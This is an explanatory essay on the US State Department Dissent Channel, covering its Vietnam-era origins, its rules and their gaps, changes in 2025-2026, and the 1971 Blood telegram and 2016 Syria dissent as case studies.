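# The State Department Dissent Channel as a Route Around Filtered Advice

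## How advice is filtered, and why the channel was created

The Dissent Channel is a procedure that lets US State Department employees send their disagreements over foreign policy to the Secretary of State and a few other senior officials without the approval of the officials in between. The department set it up in 1971 and 1972, during the Vietnam War. The Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary's own policy office, receives and answers the messages. Employees sent an average of almost nine messages a year between 1972 and 2017, according to *The State Department Dissent Channel*, by Sara Berndt, a historian at the department, and Holly Holzer, who used to oversee the channel.

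A Secretary of State cannot hear everyone. In December 1968 Richard Pedersen, about to become the department's Counselor, counted the people who reported directly to the Secretary: seven at the level of under secretary or deputy under secretary, fourteen assistant secretaries and "probably a dozen" others. His memorandum is in the State Department's *Managing the Department of State* (2006), a volume of declassified papers. Pedersen thought the Secretary needed officials to screen what came up. But he argued against putting a single career official in charge of the whole department, because that person would in effect have to filter everything before it reached the top. Some filtering is unavoidable in a large organization. It becomes a problem when facts or views are dropped or softened before the advice reaches the person who decides.

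### The ordinary route to the Secretary

Suppose a political officer at an embassy concludes that an American policy is failing. The officer drafts a cable, the official message between an embassy and Washington. The officer's section chief and then the ambassador, who directs everyone at the post, decide whether to send it and in what words. The cable then goes to the desk in Washington that handles the country, where it is one report among many. If someone at the desk thinks the point deserves a decision, they write a memorandum to a more senior official. Other offices must approve the memorandum before it reaches that official, a step called clearance.

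Under *Action and Clearance Procedures* (2023), a chapter of the State Department's internal rulebook, the Foreign Affairs Manual, one office has the "action" on each matter. That office drafts the document, chooses the clearing offices with some input from the Executive Secretariat, collects their approvals, and makes the first judgment about how high the decision should go. Every office with a substantial interest in the proposal should clear it. The drafter seeks each clearance at the lowest appropriate level and needs an "ok" from one person per office. Before the paper can go above the assistant secretaries, who head the bureaus, the responsible assistant secretary's office must also clear it.

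A clearing office that refuses to clear a proposal must promptly tell the action office why. The working officers try to settle the disagreement first, then their offices and bureaus do. If they fail, the action office must present both the proposal and the dissent to an official who outranks both sides. Staff assistants must make sure the paper explains the disagreement clearly, and the dissenting office may also try to state its case to the senior official directly. The Department therefore already has a rule, separate from the Dissent Channel, against hiding disagreement from the decision-maker.

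Views can still soften, largely because of how these rules work. The duty to report a dissent applies to offices, and one person clears for each office, so nobody has to pass on the dissent of a desk officer whose own director disagrees with them. The duty also covers only dissents that survive attempts to reconcile them, and an easy way to reconcile two offices is to find wording that both can accept. In an invented example, "the policy is failing" becomes "the policy faces challenges", both offices clear the paper, and the official at the top reads a document with no disagreement in it. This can happen without bad faith, because an officer who needs a decision this week has a good reason to drop the sentence that is holding up the paper.

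Rank makes the filtering worse. At a workshop in 1966, junior Foreign Service officers (career diplomats) complained that the Service suppressed ideas from lower levels and that fear of criticism and retaliation inhibited dissent. Andrew Scott relayed their list in The Foreign Service Journal (1970), the magazine of the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' professional body and now also their union. Scott observed that each of these "problems" suited senior officers quite well, since it kept juniors deferential and spared everyone vigorous debate that could sour personal relations. A few years later, one of the department's own reform groups found "an almost feudal quality" in the way senior and junior staff dealt with each other at its missions. These are complaints and impressions from people inside the system, and they don't measure how much information was lost.

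A made-up example with six layers between the embassy officer and the Secretary shows how modest losses compound. The layers are the section chief, ambassador, country director, deputy assistant secretary, assistant secretary and under secretary. If each passes on an unwelcome fact with probability 0.8, the fact reaches the Secretary with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Every official is fairly honest by this measure, but the Secretary still misses nearly three unwelcome facts in four. For a fact to get through nine times in ten, each layer would have to pass it on about 98% of the time.

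The calculation assumes that each official passes on an unwelcome fact with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Real officials share bosses and taboos, which can make their choices alike. If all six always made the same choice, 80% of unwelcome facts would get through instead of 26%, but the lost facts would always be the ones that nobody in the chain wants to pass on. The calculation also leaves out any second route. Adding one that works half the time, independently of the first, raises the chance that the fact arrives from 26% to 63%. A bypass channel provides such a route, letting a message reach a leader without the consent of the people who normally control what the leader sees.

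Senior officials at State recognized the problem in another department. In February 1971 Ronald Spiers, who ran the bureau that dealt with the Pentagon, wanted a superior to speak to David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, about a reorganization of embassies. In a memorandum in the same State Department volume, Spiers urged that they talk before Packard became "the prisoner of negative recommendations developed at the staff level". Spiers could ask for a conversation at that level, but a junior officer in an embassy could not.

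### From the Open Forum to the formal channel

Pressure for a route that junior officers could use came largely from the Vietnam War. Thirty-nine Foreign Service officers died violently in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia between 1965 and 1975, and younger officers saw what the war was doing to their generation. Opposition also reached the department's senior ranks. George Ball, a senior official, opposed escalation, and according to Berndt and Holzer his views were the department's worst-kept secret. In 1967 Secretary of State Dean Rusk formally recognized the Open Forum, a group of younger officers who volunteered to offer the department's policymakers new or opposing ideas.

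The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) credits Rusk with laying the groundwork for the channel and William Rogers, Secretary under Richard Nixon, with establishing it. Less careful accounts sometimes credit Rusk with the channel itself because of the Open Forum. A State Department spokesperson told reporters in June 2016 that the channel had existed since Rusk was Secretary in 1971, but Amann points out in *Dean Rusk and the dissent channel* that Rusk was teaching law in Georgia by then. Amann still thinks crediting Rusk is fair in substance.

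Reform under Rogers began as an effort to improve management. On January 14, 1970, William Macomber, the deputy under secretary for administration, spoke to staff about the department's managerial failings, and the department set up thirteen task forces to propose remedies. Two of them covered the stimulation of creativity and "openness." Macomber told Rogers that July that 250 professionals were taking part, which is consistent with about twenty members per task force. Berndt and Holzer's figure of "more than 50" looks too low.

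The task forces were still at work when Nixon sent American troops into Cambodia. A group of Foreign Service officers signed a letter to Rogers opposing the invasion, and someone leaked it to the press while it was circulating for more signatures. Nixon telephoned U. Alexis Johnson, the department's senior official for political affairs, in the middle of the night and demanded that he fire the signers at once. They kept their jobs, though Berndt and Holzer describe intense pressure to silence them.

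On May 14 the President raised the matter again, telling Rogers and Johnson that unless they acted he could no longer trust the Foreign Service. They answered that the group was small and mostly junior, and that its members had apologized. Haldeman (1970), Nixon's chief of staff, recorded in the *H. R. Haldeman Diaries Collection* that the meeting ended with no action, and grumbled that this was "one more threat with no follow-up". The same day he told Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, in a memorandum that the President wanted Turner Shelton, a former official, to provide a list of friends and opponents in the Foreign Service. In April Shelton had complained, much as the junior officers had in 1966, that the department's system rewarded conformity, but his remedy was to replace people who did not support the President. Nixon had written on a summary of that complaint, "He's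 right, of course." By July the White House had a list of people to remove from key posts, for use in discussions with Macomber, who was running the reforms.

Accounts disagree about when the Cambodia letter was written and how many people signed it, but it dates from between Nixon's announcement of the invasion in April 1970 and May 11. Gurman (2011), in *Dissent in the Kissinger Era*, ties the letter to the announcement and counts 20 officers. On May 11, AFSA wrote to assure Nixon of the Foreign Service's loyalty because it expected press coverage of a protest to Rogers over Cambodia to leave the wrong impression. The Foreign Service Journal printed the text in its June issue. Also on May 11, the FBI (1970) sent Nixon a report, from "extremely sensitive sources", that the diplomat Averell Harriman had asked another diplomat, William Sullivan, whether he was one of "the 250 individuals"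 at the department who had signed a protest. Berndt and Holzer count more than 50 Foreign Service officers but place the letter in November 1970, which is too late.

The number of signers is harder to settle. The FBI's figure of 250 is second-hand. It could be consistent with "more than 50" if the smaller figure covers only Foreign Service officers and the larger one covers every employee who signed, but that would not explain Hannah Gurman's figure of 20. The sources may also refer to different letters, since the Journal mentioned protests from "various individuals and groups", of which one became public. Rogers and Johnson told Nixon about a small group, but this is weak evidence either way because they were trying to protect the signers.

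On November 20, 1970, the task forces delivered a 610-page volume of some 500 recommendations. One was to let officers submit a dissenting statement. The department made this a right on February 23, 1971, in Management Reform Bulletin No. 9. Officers who had weighed all views and still could not concur in a report or recommendation could now dissent "without fear of pressure or penalty". The bulletin does not use the name "Dissent Channel", though many accounts date the channel from it. Berndt and Holzer point out that the new rule also set no guidelines on who could dissent, who should receive the dissent or what should happen next. That April, staff at the consulate in Dhaka used the new right to send the message that became known as the Blood telegram.

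A cable of November 4, 1971 gave the first instructions for submitting a dissent and stressed that all dissent should stay, "at least in the first instance, in-house". The Open Forum's chair objected that the instructions did not oblige the department to do anything with the dissents it received. The Forum wanted a named office that would pass each message to a small group of senior officials and respond to its recommendations. On April 8, 1972, the department formally created the Dissent Channel and gave that job to the Policy Planning Staff. The Staff received five messages in 1971 and 1972 combined.

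### Better advice, and fewer leaks

The channel was created both to get leaders better information and to keep disagreement out of the newspapers. According to the Congressional Research Service, Rogers acted on a recommendation from the task force on creativity, and the purpose was to hear "well-thought-out dissent" that would not otherwise reach the Secretary or other senior officials. Macomber was open about wanting to keep dissent private. "The right of dissent is very important," he said, adding, "But we want to keep it in the house." Gurman quotes him in The Nation's *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel*, alongside Nixon's complaint to Kissinger that "we have no discipline in the bureaucracy".

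Gurman gives the second motive most of the weight. In a 2011 article in The Foreign Service Journal, she treats the channel partly as public relations and argues that its small effect on policy is a sign of its success at quelling dissent in a way the public could support. The order of events counts somewhat against seeing the channel purely as damage control, because the wish for franker advice came before the leak. The junior officers' complaints date from 1966 and the Open Forum from 1967, and Macomber had launched the reforms more than three months before the invasion of Cambodia. Still, the task forces wrote their final reports after the leak, and the leak probably explains why the instructions of November 1971 stressed confidentiality so heavily.

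Preventing leaks and improving decisions both require a private route to the top. A department that only wants to prevent leaks can be satisfied once the dissenter has written to the Secretary instead of to a reporter, but better decisions also require somebody to read the message, think about it and be able to act on it. The November 1971 instructions would have met the first aim without the second, which was roughly the Open Forum's objection. The arrangement of April 1972 partly addressed this by making one office responsible for a response.

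Getting a message past the clearing offices is only one of the things that must go right before a bypass can correct a mistake. There are six in all, and as with the six layers in the calculation above, a failure at any one of them is enough to lose the benefit:

1. Someone in the organization notices the error.
2. That person decides to write, in spite of the effort and the possible cost to a career.
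3. The message arrives without anyone along the way stopping it or rewriting it.
4. The person who reads it has the power to change the decision.
5. That reader weighs the argument on its merits, whoever sent it and however awkward it is.
6. All of this happens while there is still time to change course.

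## What the rules promise a dissenter

The Dissent Channel's rules, set out in chapter 2 FAM 070 of the Foreign Affairs Manual, are mostly about getting a message delivered and protecting the person who wrote it. The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) is the full text of that chapter as of April 25, 1998. The department may have reworded parts since then, but later documents confirm most of the main provisions.

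### From the author to the Secretary

If the political officer from the earlier example cannot get a warning into an ordinary cable, the officer may use the channel, provided they are a US citizen employed by the State Department or the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Retirees rehired by either agency also qualify, but other retirees, contractors and foreign citizens do not.

Most of the department's workforce is therefore ineligible. In 2017 the Congressional Research Service counted 13,800 Foreign Service employees, 11,200 civil servants and 50,400 locally employed staff. The last group, mostly citizens of the host countries, made up two-thirds of the total. They often stay at an embassy for many years, while American officers move on every few years. Some of them will notice a mistake before any American does, but they need an American colleague willing to write about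 it.

A dissent message must concern substantive foreign policy. Complaints about management or personnel don't count unless they bear significantly on policy, and reports of fraud, waste or lawbreaking go to the department's Inspector General. Berndt and Holzer note that some early dissenters wrote about management problems and waste, and that the channel narrowed as the department gained an Inspector General's office in 1986 and Congress passed whistleblower laws. They also find that dissenters have objected to particular actions as well as whole policies. Some messages criticize an action as too weak or too strong, and others ask leaders to reconsider a decision before carrying it out.

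The channel is also a last resort. Authors may use it only for views they cannot communicate "in a full and timely manner" by ordinary means. Employees and their supervisors should first make every effort to report the disagreement in a normal cable, and authors should make sure no other route is open to them. This keeps use of the channel rare enough for senior officials to notice, but it can also delay dissent, because trying every other route first takes time. The word "timely" does give an author in a hurry grounds for going straight to the channel.

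Before writing, the officer may discuss the matter in confidence with the Policy Planning Staff. The message is a cable or memorandum addressed to the Staff's director. The model format opens with the author's name and post, and the chapter has no procedure for anonymous dissent. The subject line must begin with "Dissent Channel", and a cable must not carry any other label the department uses to restrict who sees a document. A mislabeled message may arrive late, reach the wrong people or expose its author.

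No office has to clear the message. The rules encourage but do not require the officer to show it to a supervisor. If the message is a cable from an embassy, the chief of mission (usually the ambassador) or a subordinate chosen by the chief of mission must promptly authorize its transmission. Authorizing it does not imply agreement. The ambassador loses the power to stop or rewrite the message, but the embassy's leadership will normally know that someone has dissented, and who. Of the six layers in the earlier calculation between the embassy officer and the Secretary, only the ambassador remains, now with a duty to pass the message on. The channel adds one new layer, the Policy Planning Staff.

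When the message arrives, the Staff must immediately send copies to five people:

- the Secretary of State
- the Deputy Secretary
- the Under Secretary for Political Affairs
- the Executive Secretary, whose office manages the flow of paper to the Secretary
- the chair of the Open Forum.

If the author works for another agency, the head of that agency also gets a copy. The Congressional Research Service's 2017 list is the same except that it omits the Executive Secretary. The Staff's director may also send the message to other senior officials in the department, for their information or for help with the reply, taking into account the message's sensitivity and the author's wishes.

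The director must acknowledge the message within two working days and send a substantive reply "normally within 30-60 working days", which is six to twelve weeks after the message arrives. The Foreign Service Journal (2022) reported the same numbers but did not specify working days.

The reply, unlike the dissent, needs clearance. The chair of the Open Forum must approve it, and the director may ask other senior officials to do so too. The chapter does not bar the officials whose policy the dissent challenges from helping to write or clear the reply. Involving them may make sense because they probably know the subject best, but they also have the most reason to defend the policy.

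### Protection for the author

The chapter prohibits penalties for using the channel, as well as pressure or discouragement against using it. An ambassador who warns an officer that a dissent would be unwise has arguably broken the rules, even if the officer has not yet written anything.

The most specific protection covers the evaluation reports that promotions depend on. A supervisor may not refer negatively to an employee's use of the channel, even indirectly, or base a poor evaluation on the judgments in a dissent message. For example, a supervisor may not write that an officer has bad judgment when the only evidence is a dissent the supervisor disagreed with. An employee who receives such comments can file a grievance. According to AFSA's *2025 Resource Hub* (2025), the employee usually goes to their own agency first and can appeal to the Foreign Service Grievance Board if the agency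 denies the grievance.

Confidentiality is the other main protection. Only the people on the distribution list and anyone the director adds may be told who wrote a message or what it says. An employee who tells anyone else faces the same punishments as one who retaliates: a reprimand, suspension or dismissal, as well as civil penalties and, in rare cases, criminal ones.

An author who suspects reprisal, a leak or deliberate delay should report it to the Inspector General, with a copy to the director of Policy Planning. The two offices consult, and the Inspector General investigates if the allegation warrants it, determines whether anyone broke the rules, and recommends action to the department's senior officers, who decide on the punishment. This arrangement works best when the offender is an ambassador or a supervisor, and less well when the offender is one of those senior officers or has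 their support. The Inspector General must reach a finding "in a timely manner", but the chapter sets no deadline and makes no provision for protecting the author's job or duties in the meantime.

### What the rules leave out

The chapter's opening policy statement promises dissenters "serious, high-level review and response", but the detailed provisions require less. The Policy Planning Staff must send the Secretary a copy, but the Secretary does not have to read it, and the duty to reply falls on the Staff's director. Antony Blinken said in 2021, when he was Secretary, that he was reading and responding to every dissent, though the rules required him to do neither.

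The rules also don't promise that a dissent will reach the President. They provide for wider distribution only to senior officials in the department, so a message about a decision the President has made will reach the President only if the Secretary or another reader takes the argument to the White House. Nobody outside the executive branch has a right to see it either. The Congressional Research Service asked whether Congress should receive notice of dissent messages or access to them, and whether that would deter people from writing. A dissenter who knew that a hostile congressional committee might read the message would probably write more cautiously, or not at all. But if the channel stays closed, no independent reader can check whether the department took the argument seriously.

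A dissent does not pause the decision it challenges. The department can carry out a policy on the day the message arrives and reply twelve weeks later without breaking any rule. The chapter doesn't define a "substantive" reply, so a letter that restates the existing policy at some length might qualify. An author who finds the reply inadequate cannot appeal. They can complain to the Inspector General about misconduct, such as deliberately delaying the message, but the Inspector General does not judge whether the policy is right.

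The Policy Planning Staff may also reject messages that do not meet the chapter's criteria, and several of those criteria are matters of judgment. The Staff can decide that a subject is really about management, or that the author could have used an ordinary cable. Under the same part of the chapter, authors are to make sure that their views are "well-grounded and well-argued", so on a broad reading the Staff could reject a message because it found the argument weak. That possibility is awkward for a channel meant to carry views that the author's superiors consider wrong.

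Some power to reject messages is hard to avoid, because if the channel accepted everything, personnel complaints and half-formed opinions could crowd out serious dissents and its readers would stop paying attention. The larger problem is that the chapter provides no check on how the Staff uses this power. It requires the Staff to copy "all incoming" dissent messages at once, but does not make clear whether this includes messages the Staff later rejects. If it doesn't, the chair of the Open Forum, whose job is to monitor the channel, may never learn of the rejections. The Staff does not have to give reasons for them or count them. It will also sometimes judge criticism of policies it helped to write.

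### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The department's current rules still include the Dissent Channel. The State Department's *Post Organization* (2026), a chapter on running embassies last updated on April 15, 2026, repeats the promise of the 1971 bulletin almost word for word, adds the Dissent Channel by name and refers staff to 2 FAM 070. However, the paragraph containing the promise dates from 2006, so it may still be there only because nobody has revised it.

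Better evidence comes from the department's rules on public communication, which it rewrote in January 2026 and amended on September 2. The State Department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026) requires employees to submit anything they want to say or write publicly about current foreign policy for advance review, even if they are speaking as private citizens. The Bureau of Global Public Affairs has two working days to review most social media posts and thirty to review a book, and in rare cases its head may prohibit the communication. Employees who skip the review risk discipline, up to dismissal. The rules exempt views sent through internal routes and name the dissent channel as an example.

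The exemption dates to at least 2005, when an earlier version of the same rules included a provision headed "No Review of Dissent Channel Communications" (State Department, 2005). It matters more now because the rewrite brought more kinds of communication under review, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *FAM Changes* (2026). The political officer can still send a dissent to the Secretary without asking the public affairs bureau, but would need its review before making the same argument in a newspaper. The review also covers locally employed staff and contractors, who cannot use the Dissent Channel under the 1998 eligibility rule. They therefore face the restrictions on public speech without the main internal alternative.

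The end of USAID removed a large group of employees from eligibility. In 2025 the administration dismantled the agency, laid off its staff and moved its remaining programs to the State Department. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reported that ten USAID and State officers sent a Dissent Channel cable opposing this, for which AFSA later gave them an award. US citizen employees of the State Department, including any who came from USAID, can use the channel. Because the 1998 rule covers only current employees, those who lost their jobs can no longer use it to report on the effects of ending programs they used to run.

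It is less clear whether the Open Forum still monitors the channel. In 2017 the Congressional Research Service described the Forum as clearing all replies, and in December 2023 AFSA's president called it "newly invigorated" in The Foreign Service Journal (2023). But since April 8, 2025, the Forum's entry in the State Department's *Office of the Secretary of State* (2025), the chapter on the duties of the Secretary's own offices, has contained only a note that it is under review. The note was still there in May 2026. The entries for the Policy Planning Staff, the Grievance Board and even the Secretary's own responsibilities carry the same note, so it is poor evidence that the department has abolished the Forum. However, readers can no longer use the chapter to confirm who checks the Policy Planning Staff's work.

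Other changes may have weakened the protections around the channel. AFSA has lost its right to bargain for Foreign Service members, and the department has been rewriting its personnel rules without consulting the union. By the autumn of 2026 AFSA had counted 43 substantive changes in the personnel volume alone. One of them dropped the standard that similar offenses should bring similar penalties. This could affect dissenters. An officer who suspects that a punishment for a minor offense is really a reprisal can try to show that colleagues were punished less for the same offense, but that comparison carries less weight without the standard.

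The office that investigates reprisals had only an acting head in October 2026. That month The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, asked the Acting Inspector General to investigate news reports that officials had asked diplomats up for promotion how they voted (*The Steady State Asks State Department Office of Inspector General to Investigate*, 2026). The department has denied the reports.

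Part of the channel rests on a law that the department cannot change on its own. Section 105(b)(3) of the Foreign Service Act of 1980 (text on govinfo) protects the freedom of Foreign Service members and applicants to submit reports and recommendations "through a separate dissent channel", whether or not their views agree with approved policy. It does not protect reports that the author knows are false or submits without caring whether they are true. In the summer of 2025, The Foreign Service Journal (2025) warned that these protections "may be on the chopping block", after the Environmental Protection Agency suspended employees who had dissented. Those employees had signed a public letter, whereas dissent channel messages go confidentially to the Secretary of State. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee was considering changes to the 1980 law at the time.

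The law protects much less than the manual does. It covers only the Foreign Service and protects only the act of submitting a dissent, so civil servants depend on the manual for access to the channel. The list of readers, the two-day acknowledgment, the reply and the Open Forum's role all come from the manual, and the 1998 chapter cites the Secretary's general authority to manage the department as its legal basis. A Secretary could therefore reduce the number of readers or remove the deadline for replies without going to Congress.

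## When the reader cannot decide: East Pakistan in 1971 and Syria in 2016

The fourth condition of a working bypass is that the person who reads the message can change the decision. The Secretary of State can do so on many questions. But presidents usually make the largest foreign policy decisions themselves, with help from a national security adviser who has a separate White House staff. On those decisions, the Secretary can at most pass on a dissenter's argument.

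In the invented example with six layers, a second route raised the chance that an unwelcome fact reached the Secretary from 26% to 63%. If the Secretary and the national security adviser must then both pass the fact on, each with the same probability of 0.8, it reaches the President about 40% of the time. Even a bypass that always reached the Secretary would raise this only to 64%, because the channel ends at the Secretary and both officials must still pass the fact on.

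Neither the April 1971 dissent from Dhaka nor the June 2016 dissent on Syria changed U.S. policy. The Secretary of State in 1971 disliked the Dhaka dissent and helped keep it from the President. The Secretary in 2016 received the Syria dissent politely and had already been making much the same argument to the President.

### Reports from Dhaka

Pakistan in 1971 consisted of two halves on either side of India. In the December 1970 election, the Awami League, which wanted autonomy for the Bengalis of East Pakistan, won 167 of the East's 169 seats and a majority in the National Assembly. General Yahya Khan, the military ruler, postponed the Assembly's opening. On March 25 the army began killing the party's supporters, along with students and many others. *The Tilt* (Gandhi, 2002) collects the cables that the American consulate in Dhaka ("Dacca" in the documents) sent in the following days.

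Archer Blood, the consul general, reported on March 28 that the army had begun "a reign of terror" and seemed to be working from a list of Awami League supporters, whom it shot in their homes. The consulate then reported that soldiers were setting houses on fire and shooting the people who ran out, had killed students at the university, and were moving on to mainly Hindu areas. By March 31 it estimated that 4,000 to 6,000 people had died. Blood wanted the United States to express its shock to the Pakistani authorities.

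Nearly all of this reached senior officials. Documents in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XI* show that on March 28 Samuel Hoskinson, an aide to national security adviser Henry Kissinger, asked Kissinger whether "simply ignoring the atrocities" was still advisable. On April 3 Secretary Rogers gave President Nixon the consulate's estimate of the dead. Kenneth Keating, the ambassador to India, wanted a prompt public condemnation. The embassy in Islamabad shared the consulate's horror but advised against turning the killings into an international political issue.

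Nixon also heard Blood's recommendation. The National Security Archive (2026) published the transcript of a telephone call in which Kissinger told Nixon that the consul in Dhaka wanted a statement condemning the West Pakistanis, and that "of course, we won't consider it". Kissinger mocked Blood as unmanly, and Nixon ordered him removed. IANS (2026), an Indian news agency, dates the call to March 28. Two days later Nixon told Kissinger that the main thing was "to keep cool and not do anything." Nixon therefore had the central facts and the consulate's main recommendation before anyone in Dhaka wrote a dissent.

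### The telegram of April 6

On April 6 twenty Americans in Dhaka, from the consulate, USAID and the US Information Service, sent the message now known as the Blood telegram. The text is in the State Department's *Telegram From the Consulate General in Dacca to the Department of State*. The signers first cited the task force proposals on "openness", then accused their government of failing to denounce atrocities or the suppression of democracy, and of failing to take forceful measures to protect its own citizens. They wrote that many people would see this as "moral bankruptcy".

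They also cited the US government's latest policy paper on Pakistan, which had defined American interests there as mainly humanitarian rather than strategic. If so, they argued, it was hard to see what the United States gained by treating mass killing as Pakistan's internal affair.

In the telegram, the signers asked for a change in policy but left specific measures for later. In a second message, on April 10, they questioned the legitimacy of the martial law regime and contrasted the world's generosity after a cyclone the previous November with its tolerance of the killings. The consulate favored a policy that included possible sanctions against West Pakistan.

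Blood did not sign the telegram, because he thought it would be improper while he was in charge of the post. But he authorized it and wrote that he agreed with it. He also argued on practical grounds that the Bengalis would probably win and create an independent Bangladesh, so it was foolish to lose their goodwill by siding with "the likely loser". Bangladesh won its independence that December, after India entered the war.

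Sources give different numbers of signers. The declassified text lists twenty names from Dhaka, while ADST, an organization that records diplomats' oral histories, counts Blood "and 29 of his colleagues". The larger figure may include nine specialists in Washington who wrote to Rogers on the same day to associate themselves with the telegram. That might also explain why Harry Kopp, a former Foreign Service officer, names the diplomat Howard Schaffer as a signer although Schaffer is not on the Dhaka list.

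The signers used an ordinary telegram because, as Blood explained, they had no other means of communication. The formal Dissent Channel was still a year away, so Kopp is not strictly correct in calling the telegram the first message in it. Gandhi more cautiously calls it one of the first "dissent cables". It is reasonable to call the telegram the first famous use of the right to dissent that the department had announced six weeks earlier.

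### How the message stopped

The telegram reached Washington at about five in the morning. By 9:35 Rogers was on the phone with Kissinger, calling the telegram "miserable" and "inexcusable". He expected it to leak, and his department was already trying to get the copies back. Kissinger said he would keep it from Nixon until after the President's speech on Southeast Asia the next day. "If you can keep it from him I will appreciate it," Rogers replied. Kissinger then said he would not pass the message on at all unless the news agencies reported it.

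The dissent had therefore reached the Secretary within about four and a half hours, without any special channel. The formal system of 1972 would have added a few more readers, all in the State Department, and still left the next step to Rogers.

Joseph Sisco, the assistant secretary for the region, drafted the department's April 7 reply, and Rogers approved it. Sisco wrote that reports of atrocities conflicted and that the department had not been silent, and he listed its public statements since March 26. According to the historians who edited the documents, none of those statements addressed the atrocities the consulate had reported.

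The dissenters weakened their case by claiming that the government was not protecting its citizens. Three days before the telegram, Rogers had told Nixon of plans to fly American families and non-essential staff out of Dhaka from April 4. The claim was therefore easy to rebut, and Rogers complained about it to Kissinger. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2004), Blood later wished he had toned down the claim and given the telegram a higher classification. Kissinger suspected that the consulate had chosen a low classification on purpose so that the message would circulate widely.

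Kissinger connects Blood's transfer from Dhaka to the dissent in his memoirs, so Nixon presumably learned of the dissent at some point. But the call in March shows that Nixon wanted Blood gone before the dissent existed. Blood left in June for a job in the personnel bureau.

How much difference did it make that Kissinger held the telegram back? What Nixon missed in early April was the news that a large group of his own officials, including specialists in Washington, thought the policy was wrong, and that the consul general expected the other side to win. He heard a version of the forecast soon enough. On April 28 Kissinger sent him a memorandum predicting a transition to greater autonomy for East Pakistan and "perhaps, eventual independence". It offered three options:

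- support whatever Yahya chose to do
- stay neutral, which meant delaying new economic aid and withholding lethal military supplies
- help Yahya negotiate a settlement, without holding back aid to put pressure on him.

Kissinger recommended the third option. Nixon wrote on the paper, "To all hands. Don't squeeze Yahya at this time." Nixon rejected pressure on Yahya when his own adviser presented it as an option, so he probably would not have accepted it from twenty officials in Dhaka.

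### The reason that nobody could answer

Yahya was carrying secret messages between the White House and the Chinese government, with which the United States had no diplomatic relations. Nixon and Kissinger hoped these contacts would lead to a visit to Beijing. Kopp writes that neither Blood nor Rogers knew about Pakistan's role. Kissinger later said the administration had to stay publicly silent on the killings to protect "our sole channel to China", though he conceded "some merit to the charge of moral insensitivity".

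The dissenters in Dhaka argued that American interests in Pakistan were humanitarian because the policy paper they had to work from described them that way. One of the main reasons for the policy was the White House's strategic interest in Yahya, which no such paper could mention. The dissenters did not know of this interest, and neither did Rogers, so he and Sisco could not mention it in their reply from Washington.

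With that knowledge, the dissenters could have asked whether Pakistan was really the only way to reach China. Burr (2002), who edited a collection of the declassified documents, shows that Kissinger had also tried the Romanian government and a French friend, Jean Sainteny, who had contacts at the Chinese embassy in Paris. On April 27, three weeks after the dissent, Kissinger was about to try Sainteny again when Pakistan's ambassador delivered a reply from Chinese premier Zhou Enlai. Calling Pakistan the "sole channel" in early April was therefore an exaggeration, but a message from Zhou had come through Pakistan in December, and Kissinger was waiting for the next one.

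The dissenters could also have asked whether a protest would have lost the United States Yahya's help. On the day of the dissent, Joseph Farland, the ambassador in Islamabad, suggested that Nixon write privately to Yahya and express "disquietude" over the loss of life, without lecturing him. We cannot know whether Yahya would have put up with that, or whether the dissenters, had they learned the secret, would have decided that an opening to China was worth a few months of silence.

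Dissenters who won the argument about China would still have had to win several others. In calls with Nixon in late March, Kissinger argued that speaking out would infuriate West Pakistan and gain nothing in the East, and Nixon complained that it would only help India. Gandhi also quotes Kissinger telling Keating in June that Nixon had "a special feeling" for Yahya.

Kissinger had an obvious reason to keep the plan from the consulate, since he expected to see its messages in the newspapers. But he also kept the plan from the Secretary of State, so nobody on the dissenters' route could compare the harm they described with the benefit he was pursuing. Only Nixon, Kissinger and a few aides could make that comparison, and they were all committed to the plan.

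Like the dissenters who used the channel to reach him, Rogers was looking for a way around an intermediary. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on a lunch of February 22, 1971, quotes the diary of H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff. Rogers had asked Haldeman for ways to send communications directly to the President instead of through Kissinger. In late April, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on his trip to Europe, Rogers speculated in public about China's motives and left Nixon and Kissinger "thunderstruck". Kissinger was in California at the time, preparing for his secret trip to Beijing.

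The White House had a private channel to people in the field, and on April 19 Kissinger used it to pass on Nixon's request for Ambassador Farland's views. Farland (1971), in *Backchannel Message From the Ambassador to Pakistan (Farland) to the Presidentʼs Assistant*, called Dhaka's reporting "tendentious to an extreme". Like Blood, he expected Pakistan to break up eventually, but he argued that sanctions would throw away what little influence the United States had and push Pakistan toward China. He also argued that a new Bangladesh would be so poor that it would want American friendship whatever had happened in 1971. These are serious arguments, but the dissenters could not answer them because the message was for Kissinger alone. Farland, too, may not have known that the White House was secretly using Pakistan to approach China. His message warned against losing Pakistan to China, and the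 record of his meeting with Kissinger about the trip dates from May 7.

### A Secretary who already agreed

By June 2016 the civil war in Syria was in its sixth year, and a cease-fire from earlier in the year had nearly collapsed. Fifty-one State Department officers signed a dissent cable calling for "targeted military strikes" against the government of Bashar al-Assad. *50 U.S. diplomats dissent of Obama's Syria policy in internal memo* (Klapper, 2016) describes the signers as mostly mid-level officials who dealt with Syria policy, while *Dozens of U.S. diplomats urge military strikes against Syria's Assad* (Walcott and Mohammed, 2016) calls them "mid- to high-level". The contents are known because someone gave a draft to reporters, including some at The New York Times, which published *51 U.S. Diplomats Urge Strikes Against Assad in Syria* (2016).

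The signers wanted to use force to bring about a negotiation. Assad's government kept breaking the cease-fire, and the violence had "overwhelmed" American policy. According to CNN (2016), they proposed a "judicious use of stand-off and air weapons", meaning missiles fired from a distance and strikes by aircraft, to strengthen American diplomacy. The logic is that a government that can break a truce without consequences has little reason to keep it or to bargain seriously. CNN also reported that the signers thought the Islamic State, the jihadist group that American forces were already bombing, could not be defeated while Assad's regime remained.

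The plan depended on Assad responding to limited strikes by negotiating. If he refused, the United States would have to choose between striking harder and backing down. Russian forces had been fighting on his side since 2015, so striking harder risked war with Russia. President Obama's policy was based on avoiding a deeper military commitment, and a Reuters report carried by VOV, the Vietnamese state broadcaster, quotes the administration's view that there was "no military solution". The signers had evidently considered this objection, since they asked for limited strikes in support of talks. They disagreed with the White House about whether such strikes would stay limited and whether they would work.

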